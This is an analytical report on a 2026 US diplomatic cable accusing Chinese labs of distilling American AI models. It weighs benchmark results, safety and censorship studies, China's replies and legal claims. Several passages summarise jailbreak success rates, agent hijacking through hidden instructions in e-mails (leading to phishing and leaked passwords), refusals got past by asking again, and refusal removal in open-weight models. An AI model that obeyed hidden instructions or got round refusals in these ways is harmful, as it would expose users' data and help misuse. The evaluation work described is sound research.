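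DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, which Satter took as a sign of China's growing autonomy. But a developer can train a model on one company's chips and run it on another's, and IAPS cited reports that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. If those reports were correct, Huawei's chips had reduced DeepSeek's dependence on American technology but had not ended it.

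DeepSeek's technical paper openly described a form of distillation in which V4 wrote its own answers and learned from the corrections of ten teacher models. Asia Times did not say whose models these were. They may all have been DeepSeek's, since laboratories routinely distil their own systems, and the number of teachers is not evidence that any of them was American. IAPS thought V4 had "likely" relied on distillation of the disputed kind, but gave no evidence specific to that model.

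The previous day's memo explains the cable better than V4's release does, although the cable and V4 share a date. A message to every post needs drafting and clearance, the cable reused the memo's language, and none of the quoted passages mentions V4. Officials knew that a major DeepSeek release was coming and may have wanted to warn foreign customers before they adopted it, but no reporting shows this. Fudan University called the timing of V4's release, a day after the memo, "strategic". This is no better supported, as DeepSeek must have been preparing the release for much longer than a day.

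### Trump's visit to Beijing

The department sent the cable less than three weeks before President Trump was due to visit Beijing, in what would be the first such trip by an American president in nearly ten years. Relations had been calmer since a truce the previous October. Axios reported that Trump was expected to seek economic concessions.

The accusation could have been useful in those talks. Just Security argued that penalties give the United States the most leverage when the president can impose them, postpone them or trade them for a change in conduct. A demarche in Beijing would have put the complaint on record before the summit, and the cable's mention of only "potential" follow-up left Trump free to settle the matter there. Alternatively, the State Department may simply have been carrying out the new policy without much thought for the president's travel plans. The timing fits both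 explanations, and nobody has reported a White House instruction that would favour either.

### Intellectual property or market share

Supporters of the cable accept its stated concern. At a hearing on 16 April, John Moolenaar, the House bill's co-sponsor, said that Chinese laboratories lacked the chips to develop leading models and preferred to "simply steal them". Just Security's article adds a military concern, that abilities taken from American models could pass from Chinese laboratories to China's armed forces and intelligence services. Supporters see the diplomacy as an overdue part of defending American research and think the government should follow it with penalties.

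Fudan University sees the cable as commercial protection for American AI companies. It argues that these companies spend billions of dollars on training a leading model, and that the investment becomes a burden if a competitor can get similar abilities cheaply. In its account, the companies therefore turned to the government, which used the language of theft and security to exclude a rival, first at home and then abroad through the cable. The Chinese foreign ministry similarly accused Washington of trying to contain China's technological development.

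Fudan also alleges a double standard, noting that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the Alpaca and Vicuna models on material from OpenAI's GPT models, and that the American company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because Alpaca and Vicuna were academic projects and Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to build on. Anthropic complained about commercial competitors that used false accounts to get something it refused to sell them.

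The State Department's other cables support the commercial reading better than the April one does. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, discussed the February cable as part of a push for access to overseas markets. In July the department told diplomats to advertise American AI products as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and resources. When reporters asked about that cable, the department referred them to an editorial by Jacob Helberg, its senior economic official, who called efforts to replace American technology with local products "backward and counterproductive", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*. The department was clearly willing to use cables to help American companies sell AI, but Reuters reported no sales pitch in the April one.

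The warning about performance sounds somewhat like marketing, because how well a model works has no bearing on whether it was stolen. But warning customers is also a common way to fight copying. Manufacturers tell people that counterfeit goods are unreliable, both to protect their own sales and to make counterfeiting less profitable.

The campaign is hard to explain by security alone, because a government that only wanted to slow Chinese AI would have had little reason to approve chip sales to China. Asia Times reported that Trump had approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China three months earlier, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 22 April that Chinese companies had not yet bought any.

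Officials may well have sincerely wanted both to stop the copying and to sell American models. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a Chinese centre for security and strategy, described a "hardening view in Washington" that connected China's progress in AI with both market access and security. The missing talking points might show which aim mattered more in April. If they included a request for action against resellers, the department probably wanted above all to stop the copying, whereas an offer of American models would suggest that it was more interested in sales.

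## Whether the cable's warnings about distilled models hold up

Reuters quoted three warnings from the cable about models distilled from American ones. The first is that such models appear to match the originals on selected tests but fall short of their full performance. The second is that distillation campaigns deliberately strip security protocols, and the third is that they undo the mechanisms that keep a model neutral and truth-seeking. A foreign official could check much of this, because anyone who has a model's weights can measure how it behaves. It is harder to establish that distillation is the cause, because a model may also do badly on a test if its developer had too few chips, too little data or other priorities.

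American and British government testers have published results for several DeepSeek and Moonshot models. Their main evaluations do not cover MiniMax, the company to which Anthropic attributed nearly four-fifths of the exchanges it counted.

### Selected tests and full performance

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which tests AI models for the standards agency NIST, evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April, the same month as the cable. It compared V4-Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks. CAISI committed to the list in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks by their results. Two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, use questions that are not public, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on the answers. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in a different programming language, while ARC-AGI-2 consists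 of abstract reasoning puzzles.

| Benchmark (scores in percent) | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics contests, average | 96 | 92 | 94 | 98 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
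| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, not public) | 46 | – | 63 | 79 |

V4-Pro was on average slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the six public tests of mathematics, science and software. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the two non-public tests and the hacking challenges, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

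To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability score $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and estimates the probability that the model solves the task:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

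The warning about performance was accurate for V4, but GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile. It came close to Opus 4.6 on the public tests but fell 14 points behind on the hacking challenges and 19 on PortBench. Its overall score of 749 is within the margin of error of V4-Pro's. Doing well on familiar tests and worse on unfamiliar ones may be typical of cheaper models. Laboratories often distil their small models from their large ones, so the resemblance could suggest that distillation produces this profile, but the warning would then apply to American products too. The mathematics contests are also too easy to separate current models, since all four scored at least 90 percent on each.

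British results put V4 a little closer to the leaders. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, a model five months older. It did worse in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, falling behind Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even then. UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 had been three to six months.

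British and American testers jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was released in July. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 percent on a test of writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking and scored 24 percent. However, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

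The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested in its headline that distillation might explain this gap. This is plausible because a distiller would have used the public versions of the American models, which refuse or block some hacking work, and so would have collected few good examples of advanced exploits to train on. The testers had to switch off some of these safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. But the gap could also exist because Moonshot put little effort into hacking or lacked the computing power to train for it. The institutes did not report how Moonshot trained K3.

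Laboratory experiments show that a student model's gains can be very uneven. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions from three commercial models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The student's score on school-level word problems rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent, while training on answers alone raised it only to 3 percent. On harder competition problems, worked solutions brought the score to between 12 and 16 percent, and answers alone brought it to 11 percent. The easier test on its own would therefore greatly overstate what the student had learned. However, the student was tiny compared with V4, and its near-zero starting score suggests that it was partly learning how to set out an answer.

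*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that when distillation was used during pretraining, student models improved more easily on unfamiliar text than on text like their training data. One teacher made its student 0.3 percent worse on familiar text but 1.6 percent better on unfamiliar text. This contradicts any general rule that distilled models only look good on the tests closest to their training. However, it provides little direct evidence about V4 or K3, because the disputed campaigns would mostly have affected later stages of training.

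The cable also said that distilled models cost far less. Whether they do depends on the model they are compared with. UK AISI estimated that V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much, on tasks that both models solved every time. CAISI found V4-Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

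### Safeguards removed, lost or never built

A Chinese laboratory that trains its own model on Claude's answers has no copy of Claude, so it cannot "strip" safeguards from it. Some of an American company's safeguards, such as programs that scan requests and staff who close accounts, are also separate from the model, and training on its answers cannot reproduce them. The new model could learn to refuse harmful requests, but only if the training data included refusals, and a developer collecting solutions to coding problems would probably discard a refusal as a failed answer.

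A distilled model could lack safeguards because its developer deliberately trained it not to refuse, because further training weakened refusals it once had, or because the developer never did much safety training. A customer would face similar risks in each case, but only deliberate removal fits the cable's wording.

Researchers have shown that refusals can weaken by accident. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took three small models that already refused most harmful requests. They distilled a larger model from the same family into each, using a standard set of harmless instructions. For comparison, they fine-tuned each small model on the same instructions without the larger model. For each model, the table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where distillation did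 the most damage.

| Student | Before | After distillation | After fine-tuning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 12% | 40% | 23% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 16% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 18% | 31% | 32% |

The researchers were not trying to remove safeguards. For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning without a teacher did about as much damage, so the cause was probably further training in general rather than copying. Formatting also mattered, since Gemma's figure rose only to 19 percent when the markers that normally set off a user's message in a chat were left out. The researchers used the teachers' full probabilities, which a customer of Claude would not have, and their models were hundreds of times smaller than V4.

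*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the disputed campaigns, using only a teacher's written answers. The researchers trained models on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them harder to jailbreak in several languages, but the models became easier to jailbreak. Jailbreaks worked on o1-mini itself only 3.1 percent of the time, and the researchers suspected that distillation had magnified the teacher's small flaws.

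The most alarming results for a Chinese model came in September 2025, seven months before the cable, when CAISI tested three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an e-mail, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those running on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. A ministry planning to let a DeepSeek model handle its correspondence would have had good reason to worry.

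Later Chinese models had patchy safeguards. UK AISI reported that V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mainly those involving reverse engineering, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network. Both results are consistent with the models having had little safety training in the first place. They don't look like the work of a developer that had systematically trained refusals away, since V4-Pro still refused at times.

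The best-documented case is Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The cable did not name Z.ai, but American agencies accused the company of distillation in September. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and the best of 30 public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, and it withstood hijacking better than the other open-weight models CAISI tested. Yet it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit step by step without any stated bad intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

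CAISI tested the American models as companies offer them to the public, including any additional filters, and ran the Chinese models without added protection. The comparisons are fair for a customer choosing between an American online service and a self-hosted Chinese model, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from the filters and how much from the models' training.

Chinese developers can train models to refuse when they have a reason to. In a study of political requests, the Chinese models refused 86 percent of those about organising or expressing opinions in China. The lack of refusals for hacking requests therefore probably reflects the developers' priorities more than an inability to add them.

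Moonshot's priorities may have changed since. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company cut hacking material from the data before releasing the weights. For an open-weight model, this makes more sense than adding refusals, which anyone with the weights can train away. This is only Moonshot's own account, but cutting hacking material is hard to reconcile with a general policy of stripping safeguards.

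The evidence supports a warning that several Chinese models are easier to misuse than leading American services. It doesn't show that their developers removed safeguards on purpose, or that distillation caused the weakness. Showing deliberate removal would require training records, or two versions of the same model from before and after the change, and nobody has published either.

### Where the neutrality wording came from

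The cable's third warning used terms from American procurement policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the order, a truth-seeking model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty, while a neutral one is nonpartisan and does not favour ideological dogmas. The order's main example of such a dogma was diversity, equity and inclusion. Kratsios's memo, and then the cable, applied almost the same words to models that Chinese companies had distilled.

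The order targeted slants that the administration believed American developers were putting into their models. A foreign ministry had no obligation to accept the order's definition of neutrality, and might have doubted that American models met it. The claim also holds only if the teacher model was neutral and truthful. A more useful question for a host government was whether Chinese models give false or one-sided answers, and on which subjects.

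### Measured censorship

The cable's warnings hold up on subjects that are sensitive in China. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the questions and BaiChuan, another Chinese model, refused 60 percent. The non-Chinese models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

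To test whether models refuse political requests because of politics or just general caution, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6, refused 86 percent of the requests set in China and 24 percent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it referred the user to official channels. The models also refused requests to organise in support of the government more often than requests to merely criticise it. This matches earlier research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that officials worry more about collective action than about complaints.

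A government that only counted refusals would miss much of the slant in these models' answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 sensitive topics, and only 12 produced an error or an empty reply. Far more often, DeepSeek left out critical material or replaced it with wording favourable to the Chinese government, sometimes after including that material in its written reasoning. Liu and colleagues found that in Chinese the models deflected requests more often than they refused them outright.

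CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An official in Mexico City or Cairo who tried the model in the local language might therefore see little wrong with it. The test used questions about subjects on which the party has an official position, so the results don't show how the model handles other subjects, such as tax. UK AISI's published tests of Chinese models covered hacking rather than politics.

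American models show some of the same influence. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave researchers answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, four American models refused 23 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. One likely reason is that companies train their models on text from the Chinese-language internet, much of which has already been censored.

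### Whether distillation explains the slant

Chinese law is a much more direct explanation for the slant than distillation. Since August 2023, rules on generative AI have required services to uphold "core socialist values" and barred content that the government considers a threat to the state or social stability. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had done so, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model Pan and Xu tested from before the rules took effect, refused only about 10 percent of questions, far fewer than later Chinese models did. They caution that such comparisons can't prove that regulation was the cause. But Chinese and non-Chinese models differed much less on less sensitive topics, which suggests that general differences in quality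 or training data don't fully explain the gap.

Distillation on its own should make a Chinese model less censored. If DeepSeek trained a model on Claude's answers about Chinese politics, the model would learn to answer questions that Chinese models usually refuse. It might also pick up some of Claude's own caution about China, but this effect is far weaker. To satisfy Chinese regulators, DeepSeek would have to add restrictions separately, as it would for a model trained entirely on its own data.

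Experiments on "subliminal learning" make this argument a little stronger. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and had it write answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a series of numbers. A student model trained on those answers picked up the same trait. The effect is most consistent when both models come from the same original model, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that they don't need to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. A Chinese student might therefore pick up an American teacher's political leanings from coding exercises that never mention politics, and so become more like its teacher. Nobody has shown that this happens with political views in models as large as V4 or K3.

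One piece of evidence does connect distillation to censorship. Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek requests that asked Claude for censorship-safe versions of sensitive questions. If DeepSeek trained its models on the answers, Claude helped it build the restrictions. But DeepSeek could have written such examples itself or had one of its own models write them, so Claude would have saved it some work without being necessary for the censorship.

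### The case for using the models anyway

An official who accepted every measurement could still reasonably choose a Chinese model, depending on the job. A ministry does not need the best model to translate documents or sort applications, and a model eight months behind the leaders in 2026 was still very capable. UK AISI warned at length about the dangers of open-weight models, but it also counted privacy, adaptability and protection from a supplier's later changes among their advantages. For a government worried about depending on either superpower, that protection could matter more than a few points on a benchmark.

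OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, was the obvious American alternative for self-hosting, but it was not necessarily better. In late 2025 CAISI published scores for gpt-oss and Kimi K2 Thinking, and Kimi was ahead on seven of eight tests, trailing only on one set of hacking challenges. On SWE-Bench Verified, Kimi solved 56 percent of the problems and gpt-oss solved 43 percent. An official who needed an open-weight model could therefore have chosen Kimi based on the American government's own figures, despite the cable's warning about performance.

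American open-weight models also share the weakness that matters most for deliberate misuse. CAISI notes that people can get around the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves, however well it resists jailbreaks. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma were two of the three models that lost refusals in the experiment by Budathoki and colleagues, and a criminal could remove the refusals from either. Users have no reason to remove a model's resistance to hijacking, however, because it protects them. A ministry choosing a model to read its e-mail should therefore give the hijacking results more weight than the refusal rates.

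The independence of CAISI, which did the testing, is also open to question because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. The administration's AI plan had ordered the tests, which compared American AI with what Lutnick called "adversary AI". Political officials could also influence when results came out. A former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were delayed for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

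This is a good reason to check CAISI's work, but CAISI does not seem to have simply produced the results its department wanted. It reported that V4 was often cheaper than a comparable American model, that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well, and that Kimi K2 Thinking was not very censored in English. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science test to make sure it was running V4 properly. British testers working separately also found V4 months behind, and academics using different methods found the same kind of censorship. What CAISI was asked to test for is a greater concern than its accuracy. The administration asked it to look for foreign influence in Chinese models, and an evaluator asked to look for American political slant might also have found some.

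A host government could repeat some of these tests itself. The V4 weights can be downloaded, and several of CAISI's mathematics and hacking benchmarks are public. According to Just Security, nine other governments, including Britain's, already share evaluation methods with the United States. CAISI keeps its PortBench, hijacking and refusal questions private, so a government would have to write its own versions. It would also need its own political questions, because the published censorship tests mostly concern China and reveal little about how a Chinese model would describe, for example, a border dispute in Southeast Asia to someone asking in Vietnamese.

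## How China answered, April to September 2026

Chinese officials responded to the accusation several times between April and September, and their responses grew longer. They have apparently never publicly mentioned the separate demarche that the State Department prepared for Beijing.

### The embassy and the foreign ministry

The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegations in Michael Kratsios's White House memo of 23 April as "baseless" and said Beijing took protecting intellectual property seriously, according to Aaj TV's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology*. Its spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, also objected to "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

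The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, about the White House's accusation. Guo called the allegations groundless and "deliberate attacks on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026*).

When Reuters asked about the cable, the embassy sent a statement with the same wording. The ministry had posted Guo's transcript at 19:19 Beijing time, early morning in Washington, so Guo probably spoke before the cable became public. The embassy seems to have answered the question about the cable by reusing a response to the memo.

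The state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* responded to the cable more directly. Its article *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026), published three days after President Trump left Beijing, opened with the Reuters report. It argued that Washington wanted to damage the reputation of Chinese AI and justify more sanctions.

Some of the newspaper's evidence was poor. It dated DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1 to September 2024, four months before the company released R1. It also cited the reviewer Lewis Tunstall as saying that DeepSeek's methods did not rely on distilling OpenAI's systems, although Tunstall had said he could not rule out such distillation. The newspaper added that Claude had sometimes identified itself as a DeepSeek model when asked in Chinese, but such answers, like V3 calling itself ChatGPT, are weak evidence of distillation.

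### The commerce ministry

China's commerce ministry gave a fuller answer on 27 July, after American officials responded to the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by threatening to investigate and sanction Chinese companies. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), a spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and that Washington was ignoring the "extremely short interval" between the releases of leading American and Chinese models, presumably meaning that Chinese developers would not have had time to copy the American ones.

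But a short interval does not rule out distillation. Anthropic said MiniMax had turned to a new Claude model within a day of its release. A developer with a nearly finished model could also fine-tune it on a competitor's answers much faster than training a new model from scratch.

On 8 September three American agencies issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distillation, and China's foreign and commerce ministries replied the next day. Mao Ning of the foreign ministry urged Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless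 allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be. In July it had promised "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests, while its September threat was specifically about action over distillation. By October, Washington had not tested that threat by putting the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List over distillation, the penalty that Congress was discussing.

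The longer Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), includes an argument that the English version leaves out. The spokesperson complained that some American AI companies abused their market position by putting broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. The ministry called these *bawang tiaokuan*, unfair terms that a powerful seller imposes on its customers, and suspected Washington of endorsing them. This was the closest any official Chinese statement came to addressing the American complaint about broken terms of service. The ministry disputed the fairness of the terms but did not claim that Chinese companies had followed them.

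In both statements the commerce ministry rejected the accusation while defending distillation as a common practice. These positions are compatible, since the ministry could deny that Chinese companies had done something and still argue that it would have been legal. But it did not deny in either statement that a Chinese company had ever trained a model on the outputs of American models. In July it denied that there was evidence of Chinese companies relying on distillation and stealing intellectual property, and in September it denied the charge of "industrial-scale" distillation.

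### What the companies have said

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond when Satter asked them about the cable. In September, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. DeepSeek's statement about R1 remains the most detailed answer from any of the three companies named in the cable, but it was about OpenAI's models and did not mention Claude.

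Stan (2026) observed in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry had not addressed the allegations against individual companies or the technical account of how they had routed their requests. As far as Stan knew, the companies had not done so either. They could have stayed silent for reasons other than guilt, since a detailed denial could give American investigators more claims to check and might reveal trade secrets. But they have not published their training records, which could best refute Anthropic's account.

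### The Chinese case and the American reply

The simplest Chinese argument is that distillation is a neutral technique. Fudan University cites the researcher Nathan Lambert, who prefers the term "synthetic data" for what the industry now calls distillation, and notes that developers everywhere train models on the outputs of better ones. The commerce ministry added that the technique helps developing countries share AI's benefits.

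The American government mostly agrees that distillation itself is legitimate. Kratsios's memo acknowledged this, and so did the September advisory, as Chen and Li (2026) pointed out in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The government objects to the false accounts and to competitors acquiring abilities that a company refused to sell them, and pointing out that everyone distils does not answer this objection.

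Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told O'Brien that separating unauthorised distillation from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". A government that punished companies based on patterns of requests could therefore penalise some that had done nothing wrong.

The double-standard argument is stronger, because American laboratories also trained their models on other people's work without permission. Fudan's main example is a lawsuit in which authors accused Anthropic of downloading about 7 million pirated books. In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, an exception to American copyright law, but let the claims over the pirated copies proceed. Anthropic agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025. When Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories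 five months later, Elon Musk asked how they dared "steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders".

An American official could reply that the court treated learning from material separately from how a company obtained it, and that Washington does the same with distillation. By that standard, both the pirated books and the fraudulent accounts were wrong. The official could then maintain the accusation against the Chinese companies, but would have to concede that Anthropic did something similar. Anthropic, however, faced a court and agreed to pay, while no court has examined the claims against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

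The commerce ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models and disclosed this in their own research reports, but it did not name the companies or reports. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi's published weights rather than by distilling Kimi, so it is not an example of this. Cursor promoted Composer 2 with a report on how it had trained the model, and acknowledged Kimi only after outside developers found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the system's responses.

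Chinese scholars also argue that the accusation protects a monopoly. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this case the day before the cable in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*. Xiao argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were becoming gatekeepers, because Washington's appeals to national security let them influence who could have advanced AI and on what conditions. Developing countries would then have to accept those companies' rules or spend years building their own systems.

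The Americans answer that copying undermines competition. Kratsios promised in his memo to protect "free and fair market competition" and to make leading American AI widely available. Anthropic complained that distillers could acquire abilities much faster and more cheaply than by developing them independently. If competitors could immediately copy every expensive advance at low cost, investors might stop funding new ones.

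A company needs some way to recover the cost of a leading model, but a ban on using the model's answers to develop competing models also protects the company from newcomers. The ban applies to a start-up in California or Nairobi as well as to a laboratory in Beijing. The Chinese argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of the terms than as a defence of using thousands of fake accounts to get around them.

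Fudan also disputes that distillation explains China's progress. It points to DeepSeek's designs for handling long texts efficiently, which a developer could not copy from another model's answers, and to the growing importance of reinforcement learning. These are good arguments against the claim that Chinese laboratories only copy, but a company can make its own engineering advances and still distil. Anthropic also says some distillers used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

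American officials, too, have been inconsistent about how much distillation helps China. The September advisory treated it as a way for China to close the gap, but on the day the agencies published it, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

### Whether distillation is theft

Fudan University says there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property, and Xiao calls the legal status of distillation ambiguous. Distillation is not theft in the everyday sense, because the American companies still have their models. The companies could try four kinds of legal claim.

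The most straightforward legal claim is breach of contract, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to develop competing models. Anthropic could close the accounts and sue, but it would have to prove who controlled them and then collect any damages in China. American courts also sometimes hold that federal copyright law overrides a website's terms. A federal appeals court in New York did so in 2022, when the lyrics site Genius sued Google for copying its transcriptions.

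Copyright is probably the weakest claim. American law protects only works with a human author, which excludes most of what a model writes by itself. The companies' standard terms also generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. Other countries may define authorship differently. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture, but awarded it to the person who had written the prompts. That reasoning would favour the distiller, who writes the prompts.

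Trade secret law offers the closest legal basis for the word "theft", because stealing a trade secret is a federal crime in the United States. A model's weights and hidden reasoning can be trade secrets, but an answer sold to a customer is hard to call secret. The law also allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. The fake accounts are important because the law does not allow a competitor to obtain secrets through misrepresentation.

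A 2020 ruling by a US federal appeals court in Atlanta helps the laboratories. Competitors of an insurance software company had used a bot to collect millions of its free online price quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that taking enough of them could amount to taking the secret database behind them. A laboratory could similarly argue that millions of answers reveal something that one answer does not. It would still have to persuade a court that a model's abilities are a secret in the same way as a database's contents.

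The fourth claim is computer misuse, which depends on how the distiller got access. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information do not break the federal hacking law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a competing model would therefore probably not break that law. But in 2016 an appeals court in San Francisco ruled against a company that kept connecting to Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A distiller that opens new accounts after a ban is in a similar position.

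The table gives a rough idea of how far each claim could reach. The details would depend on each country's law.

| Claim | Distiller in China | Reseller in a third country | Company or ministry there that runs the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Strong if it accepted the terms, but hard to enforce | Strong if it opened the accounts | None, since it never accepted the terms |
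| Copyright | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Trade secrets | Possible, especially with false identities | Possible if it knew what the requests were for | Possible only if it knew, or should have known, how the developer got the secret |
| Computer misuse | Possible after a ban or with stolen credentials | Possible, including under local law | None, since it never accessed the American service |

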